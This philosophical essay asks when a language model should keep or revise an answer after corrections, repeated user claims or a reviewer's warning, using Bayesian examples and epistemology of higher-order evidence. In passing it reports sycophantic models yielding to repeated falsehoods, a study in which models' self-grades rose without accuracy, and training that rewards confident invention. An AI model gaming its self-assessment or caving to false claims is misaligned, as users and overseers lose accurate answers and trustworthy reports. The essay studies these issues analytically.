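The Arizona researchers also studied misinformation. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to go along with false statements that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models gave way more easily on obscure topics. Bayes' rule would predict this difference, since a model that knows little about a subject starts with a less extreme probability, which the same testimony can shift enough to change its answer.

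If three independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, report that the function keeps blank rows, their ratios multiply to 729 and raise the probability from 0.3 to above 0.99. But if one user repeats that claim from a single page three times, the probability should rise to 0.79 the first time and stay there. A model that becomes more confident with each repetition is counting the same evidence again. Some models in the Arizona study alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which no steady estimate of the user's reliability would explain.

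Even a challenge such as "Are you sure?" can carry some information. Suppose users ask this after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The question then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a mistake, so a model that was 0.9 confident should lower its confidence to 0.75 and keep its answer. A model prompted with its own "Are you sure?" gets no such information from outside. Gumaan cites Huang and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that models can't reliably correct themselves without an external signal.

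Models can thus be both too stubborn and too compliant. On the same questions about latitudes, Gemma was too stubborn when it could see its first answer and too compliant when it couldn't. Training it to accept corrections more readily would have made it switch more often when its answer was visible, but would also have made it give even more weight to an adviser no more accurate than a coin flip.

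## When a model may rightly keep an answer that has been challenged

A model can keep its answer after a correction without ignoring any evidence. The correction may be too weak to justify a change, as when the documentation raises the probability of "keeps blank rows" only from 0.05 to 0.32. Or the model may know that the correction is false, as it might in Case B.

Other challenges are harder to judge because they are about the model's analysis rather than the function itself. Suppose a programmer pastes in the function's source code. The model traces it line by line and correctly concludes that the function keeps blank rows. A separate reviewing program then warns that analyses like this one usually contain a mistake, without pointing to one. Nine out of ten of its warnings have been right. This one is wrong, but the model can't tell. Should it still believe that the function keeps blank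 rows?

### Doubting a sound analysis

The reviewer's warning is higher-order evidence, since it is about the model's reasoning. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) compares two reasons for becoming less confident that tomorrow will be sunny. A new weather forecast doesn't imply that the earlier opinion was unreasonable, whereas discovering that one's predictions are always too optimistic does imply this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, some philosophers also count facts about a belief's origins as higher-order evidence, such as the fact that a person would have had a different religion if they had grown up elsewhere. A model might similarly get evidence that it would have given the opposite answer if its training data had ended a year earlier.

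In Christensen's main example, he has just drunk a coffee when experimenters give him a puzzle with two premises, that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He concludes with certainty that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people fail such puzzles almost every time, while they feel perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks his confidence should drop sharply, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune and his reasoning was flawless. He asks whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer or, if the answer were a dose for a critically ill patient, to prescribe it without consulting anyone.

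But the facts of the puzzle still guarantee the answer, regardless of the coffee. Christensen concludes that he has to "bracket" his original reasons, or set them at least partly aside, even though they are good ones.

The model's case shows what bracketing does to the probabilities. Let H be that the function keeps blank rows. If the code is part of the model's evidence and settles the matter, H has probability 1 whatever the reviewer reports. To take the warning seriously, the model has to set the code aside and consider only that it reached this conclusion, and that analyses with such warnings are sound one time in ten. Suppose that sound analyses are always right, that unsound ones are worthless, and that H is 0.3 probable on the model's other evidence, as before. Then the probability of H is

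0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

The warning removes most of the evidence the analysis had added, but it doesn't itself support "drops blank rows". That answer is now more likely only because the model's other evidence already favoured it.

When a model brackets the pasted code, it gives up H even though the code still supports H. Ordinary defeaters don't have this drawback. If the code turns out to belong to a different library, for example, the model's evidence no longer supports H, so the model loses nothing by giving H up. Christensen accepts that there is something regrettable about bracketing, even if it is the most rational response available.

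He also points out that this kind of evidence can matter to one person and not to another. A friend who drank no coffee can know about the drug and remain certain about Ferdinand. With language models, which ones a warning affects depends on what it is about. If the reviewer has found that a model often misreads loops, the warning applies to every copy of that model, but a different model that has read the same code can stay confident.

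### Three views of the warned model

Suppose the model accepts the warning but keeps its answer. It then believes H while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify H. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after ordinary akrasia, which is doing what you think you shouldn't.

Christensen and Sophie Horowitz hold defeat views, on which the warning removes the model's justification for H, so it should give up its answer. Agolli thinks their strongest argument is one that Horowitz and Adam Elga have made against akrasia. An akratic model could combine its two beliefs and conclude that its evidence must be misleading about blank rows. It could dismiss every warning this way, each time relying on the conclusion the warning had called into question. But as *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* explains, Horowitz thinks akratic beliefs are usually irrational but sometimes rationally required,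 depending on whether the evidence is of a kind that guides people towards the truth or away from it. Source code normally guides a reader towards the truth, so her exceptions probably don't help the model.

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, agrees that akrasia is irrational but draws the opposite conclusion about misleading warnings. He argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is always a mistake in rationality. Suppose the code rationally requires the model to believe H, but the warning makes it rational for the model to think that it must not believe H. If the model accepts the warning and doesn't believe H, it lacks a belief that rationality requires. If it accepts the warning and still believes H, it is akratic. Neither state is rational, so it can't have been rational to accept the warning. On this right-reason view, the model should keep its answer and reject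 the criticism.

The thesis covers only mistakes about rationality itself. If the reviewer had wrongly warned that the software had cut off half of the code, the model could rationally have believed the warning, because that would have been an ordinary mistake about a file.

Christensen could accept every step of Titelbaum's argument and still deny that the code requires belief in H once the warning has arrived. Titelbaum therefore needs a further argument against rules that always defer to outside sources. He considers the rule that people should believe whatever a reliable source tells them. If a reliable source tells them never to believe what they are told, anyone who follows the rule ends up akratic. An exception for statements about the rule itself doesn't solve the problem, because several rules with such exceptions can still undermine one another. This problem is serious for a complete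 theory of rationality, but less serious for a developer who wants a model to defer to a code reviewer, since the reviewer judges only code, not the rule.

*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) rejects Titelbaum's thesis. People can rationally hold false beliefs about any other subject, so it would be surprising if rationality were an exception. The right-reason view also offers little guidance. A model that had misread the code might find its analysis just as convincing and be just as sure that it was entitled to ignore the reviewer. Titelbaum replies, in effect, that he is evaluating sets of beliefs, not giving instructions. He may be right about which beliefs are free of rational flaws, but a model that can't tell whether it reasoned well needs another way to decide whether to keep its answer.

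On a third view, known as level-splitting, the code can justify the answer while the warning justifies the doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues for this view by raising a puzzle for defeat. One correct rule is to believe what follows from the code, and a misleading warning doesn't change what follows. If another correct rule is to suspend judgment whenever there is evidence that one's reasoning was flawed, the model must both believe H and not believe it. If the second rule is ranked above the first, the model could still get misleading evidence that the ranking is wrong. Either there is always a further ranking, or there is eventually a rule that no evidence can call into question. Lasonen-Aarnio finds neither option attractive and concludes that a belief can remain rational despite strong evidence that it isn't. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order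 Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, defends defeat against her argument, partly by adding an account of what justifies withholding judgment.

Brian Weatherson defends level-splitting with an example about action. Frances correctly believes that it is right to lie to prevent a serious wrong. Then brilliant Kantian professors give her excellent reasons to think that lying is always wrong. When a man with an axe asks where her flatmate is, Weatherson thinks she should lie, and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum objects that whatever gives her reason to believe the professors also gives her reason to act on what they say. The same objection applies to the model. If the reviewer's record is good enough to convince the model that its analysis is probably unsound, it is odd for that record to have no effect on the model's confidence in H.

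The defeat view is the most sensible one to follow for a model with nothing else to go on, because such a model can't tell sound analyses from unsound ones. But some models may be able to.

### The case for always deferring

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that a belief may still be rational after a warning, but that whoever keeps it is open to criticism for a bad disposition, a general tendency that usually leads them away from the truth. Agolli uses this idea to build the best defence he can of a simple design rule he calls the veto, under which a model withdraws any conclusion that its self-assessment classifies as unjustified.

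The veto goes further than the claim that akrasia is irrational. A model can escape akrasia by dropping either its answer or its criticism of the answer, but the veto always requires it to drop the answer.

To defend the veto as a policy, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that a reliable reviewer has warned against. Of these, 900 rest on unsound reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. He counts reasoning as sound if it responds competently to the available information, even if that information is misleading. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. Always deferring to the warning therefore scores 0, while always keeping the conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800.

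A model that gave up only the unsound conclusions would score 100, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can normally do this. She compares it to a climber's double-checking her equipment only when she has made a mistake. The climber would have to be sensitive to a mistake she hadn't noticed. If models also lack this sensitivity, always deferring is the best they can do.

Agolli replies that one part of a model might be sensitive to a mistake that another part can't detect. The process that decides whether to keep an answer could use an internal signal that tracks sound reasoning, while the model's self-assessment has neither access to that signal nor a record of how well the model's decisions to keep answers have turned out. He calls such a model dissociated.

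Suppose the signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. The model then has a third option.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always keep | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep only when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The model does better by following the signal than by deferring to the reviewer, even though the reviewer's warnings are right nine times out of ten. Of the 140 conclusions the model keeps, 68% are sound, compared with 10% of all the conclusions that drew a warning.

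How good does the signal have to be? Let π be the share of sound conclusions, v the value of keeping a sound one, and w the cost of keeping an unsound one. Let s be the probability of the signal when the reasoning is sound, and u its probability when the reasoning is unsound. On average, following the signal earns πsv − (1 − π)uw for each conclusion, while deferring earns nothing. Following the signal is therefore better exactly when

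s / u > (1 − π)w / (πv).

With π = 0.1 and v = w, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Agolli's signal has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so it is easily good enough. A signal present in 60% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones has a ratio of only 6. A model that followed it would keep 60 sound conclusions and 90 unsound ones, for a score of −30.

The threshold also rises with the stakes. If an unsound conclusion does three times as much harm as a sound one does good, the ratio has to exceed 27. Keeping the answer on the basis of Agolli's signal then scores 95 − 135 = −40, which is worse than deferring. A model with this signal might reasonably keep its answer about blank rows for a throwaway script, but defer to the reviewer if the script will delete customers' records.

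### When a good critic is wrong

So far, the model's self-assessment has accepted every warning. Agolli next gives it information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect check of the disputed step. The self-assessment now approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. The model itself still keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present.

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | What happens |
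|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Kept and approved |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Kept but rejected |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Given up but approved |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Given up and rejected |

The self-assessment approves 38 + 2 = 40 sound conclusions and rejects 44 + 836 = 880 unsound ones, so it is right in 920 cases out of 1,000. But the veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the model would otherwise keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. With the veto, the model would keep only 39 conclusions, those it already keeps and its self-assessment approves, and its score would fall from 50 to 37.

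This happens because the 101 cases are not a random sample. A conclusion is included only if the signal is present, and the signal is much more likely when the reasoning is sound. The self-assessment's many easy successes, such as the 836 unsound conclusions that the model gives up anyway, are no evidence of its accuracy in these 101 cases.

The figure of 920 is also less impressive than it looks. Since 900 of the conclusions are unsound, a self-assessment that rejected everything would be right 900 times. The signal is right in 95 + 855 = 950 cases, so it is more accurate overall in this example. But the result is close. The veto would have improved the score if seven of the 57 sound conclusions had been unsound, or if the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were more than about 1.3 times the credit for keeping a sound one. The example proves that a reliable self-assessment can be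 a bad reason to withdraw an answer, but not that this is common.

The rejected conclusions still deserve more suspicion, because 44 of the 101 are unsound, compared with one of the 39 approved in the self-assessment. Suppose the model can verify a conclusion before reporting it, that verification always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and that each check deducts 0.2 points. Reporting the 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. The best policy is to keep all 140 conclusions but verify only the rejected ones.

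The answer is easy to check in the programmer's case. The model can keep its answer, mention the reviewer's doubts, and test it by loading a small file with one blank row. If it instead repeats "keeps blank rows" as though nobody had objected, it makes no use of the warning, even though its answer is right.

A better long-term repair is to let the self-assessment use the signal, or to give it a record of how often the model's kept answers have proved sound. It could then approve the 57 sound conclusions, along with the 44 unsound ones it can't tell apart from them, and the model would no longer be akratic. Elga and Horowitz's objection to circular reasoning wouldn't apply, as long as somebody established the record by checking past answers against the facts. Agolli adds that the self-assessment should keep its own checks. If it learned to approve whatever the model keeps, it would no longer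 indicate which answers need verifying.

### Stubbornness and sound judgment

A model that follows a good signal can look just like a stubborn one. Agolli compares a justified answer with that of an auditing agent that sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and the agent has no other evidence. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. The agent should give up its answer, unlike in the programmer's case, where the criticism should be rejected.

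He illustrates this with two models that each receive 1,000 warnings, 900 of them accurate. Each keeps 140 conclusions, all of which its own self-assessment rejects. In the first model, 95 of the 140 are sound, so it scores +50, and a veto would lower that to zero. In the second, only 45 are sound, so it scores −50, and a veto would raise that to zero. Both models have the same number of warnings and conflicts, so nobody can tell from those counts which one needs the veto. A model that kept 14% of its conclusions regardless of their quality would also keep 140, but only 14 of them would be sound, and it would score −112.

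Training a model to make its answers and self-assessments agree is risky for the same reason. The model could learn to reason better, but it could also learn to abandon good answers or approve bad ones. Agolli cites a study by Africa and Ting in which models' grades for their own work determined their rewards, and the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. He therefore proposes that a model should always examine an answer more closely after a negative self-assessment. He would require it to withdraw the answer only if there is evidence that such withdrawals help in cases where the model would otherwise keep its answer.

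This is a sensible rule, but nobody has yet found a dissociated model. The closest evidence is that Gemma kept its answers against contrary advice when its confidence was above a threshold, that probes can detect wrong answers, and that models have limited access to their own internal states. As Agolli acknowledges, no study has measured a signal of sound reasoning rather than correct answers. A signal of correctness would favour a lucky answer over a reasonable one that is wrong because of an error in the documentation. The results also don't show that such a signal affects which answers a model keeps after a credible warning while being unavailable to the model when it assesses itself.

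The first of Agolli's four proposed tests needs a collection of analyses whose soundness researchers already know, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning. Researchers should include both accurate and misleading warnings, and vary how reliable and how assertive the reviewer is, so that a model can't treat a confident tone as a sign of truth. They then measure how much more often the signal is present when the reasoning is sound.

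They have to measure this ratio among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. In Agolli's example, it rejects 940 conclusions, 60 sound and 880 unsound, so the threshold is 880 / 60 ≈ 14.7. A signal with a ratio of 12 would be worth following if the self-assessment accepted every warning, but not once it has used its own information to reject a conclusion.

In the second test, researchers alter the signal and leave the warning alone, then alter the reviewer's record and leave the signal alone. In a dissociated model with a strong signal, weakening the signal should change whether the model keeps its answer but not its self-assessment. Changing the reviewer's record should do the reverse. This would also help to show that the model has two conflicting attitudes, since a model that answers "keeps blank rows" to one prompt and "my analysis doesn't justify that" to another may have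 neither belief. To attribute both, Agolli would want the model to rely on the answer in its further work, and its doubts to affect what it reports and verifies.

In the third test, researchers compare a veto, training for agreement, and giving the self-assessment access to the signal, using analyses the model hasn't seen in training. Agolli predicts that the veto will make the model give up more sound conclusions after misleading warnings, and that access to the signal will reduce conflict without making the model worse at deciding what to keep. The fourth test checks whether training has changed the self-assessment or only what the model reports. A model that has learned to express approval might still be able to locate the error when asked about it differently.

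A simpler experiment could test whether a model is merely stubborn. Researchers could give the model many of its own analyses, plant a mistake in half of them, and attach the same warning to all. A stubborn model would keep the conclusions of altered and unaltered analyses equally often. If the model kept far more conclusions from the unaltered ones, it would be responding to something about the reasoning, although researchers would still have to test whether its self-assessment could detect the same thing.

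### Is the signal part of the model's evidence?

If the signal is evidence, a model that follows it has stronger evidence that its analysis was sound, so it isn't ignoring the warning. The warning alone leaves a 10% chance that the analysis was sound, and adding the signal raises it to 68%. On the same assumptions as before, the probability of H rises from 0.37 to 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. Even a defender of defeat could then allow the model to keep its answer, because the signal is also higher-order evidence. The fault would be in the self-assessment, which left the signal out.

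Agolli and mentalists can count the signal as evidence if it represents whether steps of the reasoning succeeded, but accessibilists can't, because a dissociated model's self-assessment has no access to the signal. On E=K, the model would have to know that the steps succeeded, and a state that merely makes it less likely to give up an answer isn't knowledge of that. On Simion's account, as with the pattern in Case E, the verdict depends on whether the signal is more like a perception or like a wish that happens to track the truth.

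If the signal isn't evidence, following it still scores 50 points and deferring still scores 0. A developer would have good reason not to install the veto, even if the model's belief in H were unjustified. Whether the model ignored the warning would then depend on what else it did. If it kept the answer but told the programmer about the warning and suggested a test, it took the warning into account.

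The warning can also be about the signal. Suppose the reviewer has noticed that this model is often wrong about loops when it seems most confident. Among the analyses this reviewer picks out, the signal might be present in 12% of the unsound cases instead of 5%. Its ratio would be only 7.9, and a model that kept following it would score 95 − 108 = −13, worse than deferring every time.

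## What kind of fault ignoring evidence could be in a model

Suppose the model in Case A has no good reason to keep its answer. The documentation is reliable, nothing undermines it, and the model still repeats that the function drops blank rows. People who complain that it "ignored the evidence" could be making any of four charges, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- Substandard output: the answer falls short of a standard for answers. A misprinted timetable does too, so the model doesn't need beliefs or evidence.
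- Malfunction: the model has a function, as a heart or a can opener does, and it didn't work in the way that normally fulfils that function.
- Irrationality: the model has beliefs and evidence, and didn't respond to the evidence as it ought to.
- Blameworthiness: the model is a fitting target for blame and has no excuse.

A model can be irrational even when its answer is accurate, though irrationality is a more demanding charge than inaccuracy. In Case B the model's answer is true, but the model may be as irrational as in Case A.

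### Substandard output

The answer in Case A is false and also contradicts the document the programmer supplied. A model's answers can also be judged by how firmly it states them. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models have beliefs but holds that people can still assess their outputs as claims to knowledge, which should be only as firm as the grounds for them. He imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is accurate, but it states every answer flatly, so users who trust it are wrong 30% of the time.

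An output can be bad by this standard even when the model has handled its evidence perfectly. If the documentation raises the probability of "keeps blank rows" only to 0.32, the model is right to prefer "drops blank rows" but wrong to state it as certain.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also set standards for AI systems, including competence and openness to being proved wrong, without deciding whether those systems form justified beliefs. Such standards are enough for many practical purposes. But a model that rejected the documentation and a model that never received it can produce the same false sentence, and this charge applies equally to both.

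### Malfunction

*Resistance to Evidence and Epistemic Proper Function* (Simion 2024) compares resistance to evidence with lungs that don't take up oxygen. The comparison relies on her view that a part of a system, such as a heart, gets its function from past benefits that help explain why the part still exists.

A part that has a function is subject to a norm that it should work in the way that fulfils the function reliably enough in normal conditions, meaning conditions like those in which it acquired the function. A part can meet this norm and still fail to fulfil its function. A heart that beats normally in a vat of orange juice is working properly, although it pumps no blood. Similarly, a model that accepts the mistaken page in Case B may be working properly, although it ends up with a false belief.

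Simion holds that human cognitive capacities have the function of generating knowledge, because knowing about food and predators helped our ancestors survive. She thinks they resemble lungs more than hearts, because a heart can work properly whatever liquid it receives, while lungs have to take up the right thing. Lungs can fail by taking up carbon dioxide, or by not taking up oxygen that is easily available. In the same way, a cognitive capacity malfunctions if it turns wishes into beliefs, or if it doesn't produce a belief for which sufficient evidence is easily available.

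A model could rely on the wrong input, for example by repeating an answer because it is already in the conversation, as Gumaan's models did with failed tool calls. It could also fail to use the right input, for example by skipping a short page.

Simion doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. If belief requires a probability of 0.9, then a page that makes "keeps blank rows" 0.79 probable doesn't require the model to believe it. But the page also leaves "drops blank rows" at 0.21, which is too low for belief on any plausible threshold. So it is safer to say that the model malfunctioned by keeping its old belief than to say that it malfunctioned by not adopting the new one. Simion's broader version of the principle, in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, covers this case because it also counts a capacity as malfunctioning when it takes up evidence but fails to update accordingly.

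In support, Simion cites findings that brains which change unusually little in response to their surroundings learn slowly and function badly. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, but its activity does, and that activity is the better comparison to changes in the brain. The findings also concern a general lack of responsiveness. If a model uses documentation correctly in 99 conversations out of 100, the one failure is closer to an isolated lapse than to a general disorder.

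### What training selects for

Whether the model in Case A malfunctioned depends on what its function is, and that depends on what earned high scores in training.

DeVilling argues that training rewards a model for confidence whether or not it has grounds for it. In a common training method, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the raters' choices to build a second model that scores further answers. According to DeVilling, raters prefer helpful, complete and polished answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty. DeVilling therefore describes a model that confidently invents something as "working as trained".

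A small calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose raters approve of every confident answer that is right. They notice a fraction d of the wrong ones and approve of the rest. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating it confidently wins approval with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − p)d.

Suppose also that raters approve of "I'm not sure" half of the time. If they notice only 20% of errors, they approve of even a confident wrong answer 80% of the time, so a confident answer always wins approval more often than "I'm not sure". If they notice 90% of errors, a confident answer wins approval more often only when p is above 0.44. A rater with the documentation at hand can easily see that "drops blank rows" contradicts it, so DeVilling's argument is weaker for Case A than for claims that raters can't check.

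DeVilling's evidence is also limited, and comes mostly from studies published between 2022 and 2024. In one, by Ayers and colleagues, evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians' answers, but nobody separately assessed the answers' accuracy. The study illustrates how approval can differ from truth, but it doesn't establish how much it does in training today. Developers also train models on programming problems with automatic tests, where a wrong answer gets no reward, however polished it is. And in one of DeVilling's own examples, a model without access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo, then apologizes and withdraws its answer as soon as the user questions it. A model that had learned only to please people would presumably give way in Case A too.

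Training probably selects for both truth and approval. The model's reading capacity could have both functions under Simion's definition, which only requires that a benefit help explain why a capacity exists.

A harder problem is that, as with other artefacts, high scores benefit developers and users, but not obviously the model.

### Proper functioning by a bad design

Simion and Christoph Kelp distinguish two kinds of function an artefact can have in their account of trustworthy AI. Its design function comes from its designer's intentions. It can also acquire a historical function by benefiting its users, as knives have by cutting, if people still make it because of that benefit. If the two functions conflict, the historical one generally prevails.

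On this account, an AI system is trustworthy at a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions give it. A program that diagnoses cancer ought to recognize tumours in the same minimal sense that a heart ought to pump blood, and it doesn't need good will or any other human virtue.

J. Adam Carter accepts that AI systems can have obligations of this kind, but he doubts that such obligations explain trustworthiness in general. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. If obligations from every function count, the system is perfectly trustworthy as long as people keep watching, even if it recommends conspiracy theories. If only the function of representing the world accurately counts, the cancer program still qualifies. But Carter thinks ChatGPT's function is fluent conversation and AlphaCode's is writing useful programs, so neither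 they nor the recommender would qualify.

His dilemma also arises if developers notice that users often talk their model out of right answers, and so reward it for keeping its answer whenever somebody objects. The resulting model rejects the documentation in Case A. If every function counts, the model is doing what it should. It is failing if only accuracy counts, but then somebody first has to establish that it has the function of being accurate.

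One possible solution is Flores's suggestion that some capacities have the function of generating knowledge, while others interfere with them. The model's habit of sticking to its position would then be a form of interference, like a tight corset that keeps someone with healthy lungs from taking in enough air.

If no part of the model has the function of generating knowledge, then when it ignores evidence it is working properly but is badly designed. Simion's discussion of the mafia helps explain what is bad about the design. Mafia practices may have functions, and so norms for carrying them out well, but these norms have no force outside the mafia because the mafia isn't valuable. Epistemic norms have wider force because knowledge is generally good for us, and Simion would no longer claim this wider force if that changed. The programmer needs the truth about the blank rows, even though the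 model doesn't need true beliefs about them to survive. The criticism of the model therefore has wider force because of the people who rely on it.

Özer (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis of Artificial Intelligence as an Agent Without Responsibility*, argues that false outputs are structural consequences of how language models work, not isolated malfunctions. But a structural cause doesn't rule out malfunction, since lungs with a congenital defect malfunction from birth. Özer also says that models have no internal mechanism for telling true from false, which is hard to reconcile with probes that separate right answers from wrong ones.

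### Irrationality when the weights are fixed

Something can malfunction without being irrational, as lungs can. The model in Case A is irrational only if it has a belief, has evidence against that belief, and ought to have responded to the evidence. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If the model's weights are fixed and no wording of the question would get it to use the documentation, it apparently can't respond to the evidence, so by that principle it isn't true that it ought to respond.

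People face a similar problem, because they can't choose their beliefs at will. Simion discusses three explanations of how "ought" can apply to beliefs anyway. Richard Feldman compares believing to playing a role, such as teaching. On his view, teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if an incompetent teacher can't, and anyone who forms beliefs ought to follow the evidence. Matthew Chrisman treats the "ought" as describing how things should be, just as a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour although it can't choose to. Hilary Kornblith bases it on desires, since true beliefs help people get whatever else they want.

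All three explanations could apply to a model. It may have the role of answering from documents, and if its goal is to write a working script that counts rows, a true belief about blank rows will help. Simion objects that roles and standards can be bad or trivial. A mafia boss has a bad role, and the standard that a bed ought to be made by eight in the morning is trivial, since a bed still unmade at nine is hardly defective. She also argues against Kornblith that a desire for truth is only as good as the desires it serves. The objection to roles is especially serious for models, because a company can give a model the role of never conceding a point.

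Simion (2023), in *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe*, makes her own proposal, what she calls a restricted "ought implies can", in which the "can" applies to a kind of thinker and not to the individual. This is why George's prejudice doesn't excuse him.

For models, this gives a clear answer in two situations. If a model ignores the documentation under one wording of the question but uses it under others, it can respond to the documentation in any ordinary sense, and its fixed weights don't excuse ignoring it. If no model of its kind could use the correction, for instance because the programmer pasted in thousands of lines of compiled code without explanation, the model isn't irrational for missing it, just as people aren't irrational for failing to see every logical consequence of their beliefs.

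The case is harder if this model fails under every wording while similar models succeed. On Simion's proposal, it still ought to have responded. But the comparison with similar models should depend on abilities that the model itself has. Otherwise, the proposal might only rank the model below its peers, and an unchanged model could become irrational when a developer releases a better one. If the model can read the page, draw conclusions about blank rows and revise other answers in light of other documents, it has every ability the task requires, and something is stopping it from using them together. If it lacks one of those abilities, its failure is a limitation rather than irrationality.

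Simion argues that evidence can oblige us to believe something, not merely permit us to. Suppose Mary reports that a train leaves at eight, and an equally reliable person reports that it leaves at seven. The second report obliges a listener to become less confident in eight o'clock, but Mary's report still carries some weight against the second. Simion thinks a permission couldn't outweigh an obligation, so Mary's report must create an obligation too. Simion's opponents might reply that Mary's report only reduces how much the listener has to revise. Case A doesn't depend on who is right, because the model is irrational if it ought to give up "drops blank rows", even if it could rationally answer "I don't know" instead of "keeps blank rows".

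### What blame requires of its target

A belief can be unjustified without being anybody's fault. Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, compares two people who fall for the same fallacy. One has learned to avoid it and can recognize it, while the other has never learned to and can't. Both have unjustified beliefs, but only the first is blameworthy. So even if a model with fixed weights can be irrational, the fixed weights may excuse it from blame.

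Brown's main example is Maud, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that she is. She comes to believe that the President is in New York, although television is apparently showing him live in Washington. She understands how strong this evidence is but dismisses it. Her friends may rebuke her or get angry, but they wouldn't punish her or demand an apology, so Brown thinks blame can take many forms. Brown adapts George Sher's account of moral blame as a set of dispositions, such as a tendency to rebuke somebody, that arise from a belief and a desire. In the epistemic version, the blamer believes that somebody has believed badly and wishes they hadn't.

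The model in Case A resembles Maud if it can quote the documentation, agrees that documentation is more reliable than memory, has no reason to distrust this page, and still keeps its answer. If it can't infer what "returns one record for every line in the file" implies about blank rows, it is more like the person who can't recognize the fallacy.

Brown also distinguishes blaming people from trying to improve them. Medical treatment or a calm talk with a small child might improve behavior, but neither has to involve blame. An angry rebuke can be unfair even if it works. Retraining a model is closer to medical treatment. If a programmer writes "How can you be so stupid?" and the next answer is right, that doesn't show the model deserved the rebuke.

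Cameron Boult's *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame* explains epistemic blame as a change in a relationship. Some philosophers, such as R. J. Wallace, think that blame must involve emotions like resentment, which seem excessive when a friend merely believes that a lottery ticket is due to win. Boult builds instead on T. M. Scanlon's account of moral blame. If Terrence promises to collect a friend from the airport and doesn't show up, the friend may stop taking him at his word, and this change in their relationship can be blame. Boult thinks people also have epistemic relationships, made up of their intentions, expectations and attitudes towards one another as thinkers. On his view, we blame someone epistemically when we change this relationship because we judge that they have fallen short.

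A programmer who stops relying on the model for questions about the library seems to fit this description, though people also stop relying on a broken thermometer. Boult discusses a counterexample in which Rosemary expects her son to fall short in caring for her when she is old and arranges other help, apparently without blaming him. *Epistemic Blame Isn't Relationship Modification* objects that the account can't distinguish blameworthy people from people with an excuse. This difficulty is acute with models, because the programmer has reason to trust the whole system less even if its software cut off the page before the model received it.

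Boult (2023), in *Epistemic blame as relationship modification*, answers a similar objection from Smartt, who he thinks has misunderstood the role of the judgment that a relationship is impaired. That judgment could distinguish blame from how we treat a thermometer, since nobody has an epistemic relationship with a thermometer. But people can lower their trust without blaming anyone, and Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, develops a rival account of why they lower their trust in irrational believers. If the programmer is only taking a precaution, the model only has to be unreliable.

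For the programmer to blame the model in Boult's sense, the model would need to be part of an epistemic relationship, presumably with expectations and intentions of its own. The relationship would also have to last. If each conversation creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might, the agent that ignored the documentation no longer exists when the programmer decides to trust the next one less.

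Brown's account requires less of a model than Boult's. A model with beliefs, a grasp of the evidence and the ability to respond could perhaps meet its requirements. Nobody has established that current models have all three in the way Maud does, so it is premature to call them blameworthy.

### Instructions to distrust users

A company that deploys a model can add instructions that users don't see. Suppose it warns the model that people often paste in altered documentation. This is evidence about the page. If it gives the model good reason to think that 60% of pasted pages are altered, and that an altered page is equally likely to support either answer, the page in Case A is much less informative. The probability of finding "keeps blank rows" on it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 if the function keeps them, and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34 if it doesn't. Starting from 0.3, the probability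 that the function keeps blank rows rises only to

(0.3 × 0.66) / (0.3 × 0.66 + 0.7 × 0.34) ≈ 0.45.

The model can then reasonably keep preferring "drops blank rows", though not confidently. It has responded to its evidence, so it doesn't need an excuse.

If the warning is false and hardly any pages are altered, the model was unlucky, because it had reason to believe something false. Philosophers who hold that we should believe only truths, or only what we know, will still say that its belief violates their norm, but they will want to excuse it. *Blame and wrongdoing* (Brown 2017) examines several accounts of how someone can break a norm blamelessly. Some appeal to what the person believes, and others to their epistemic position. Either kind could excuse this model if it believes the warning and has good reason to.

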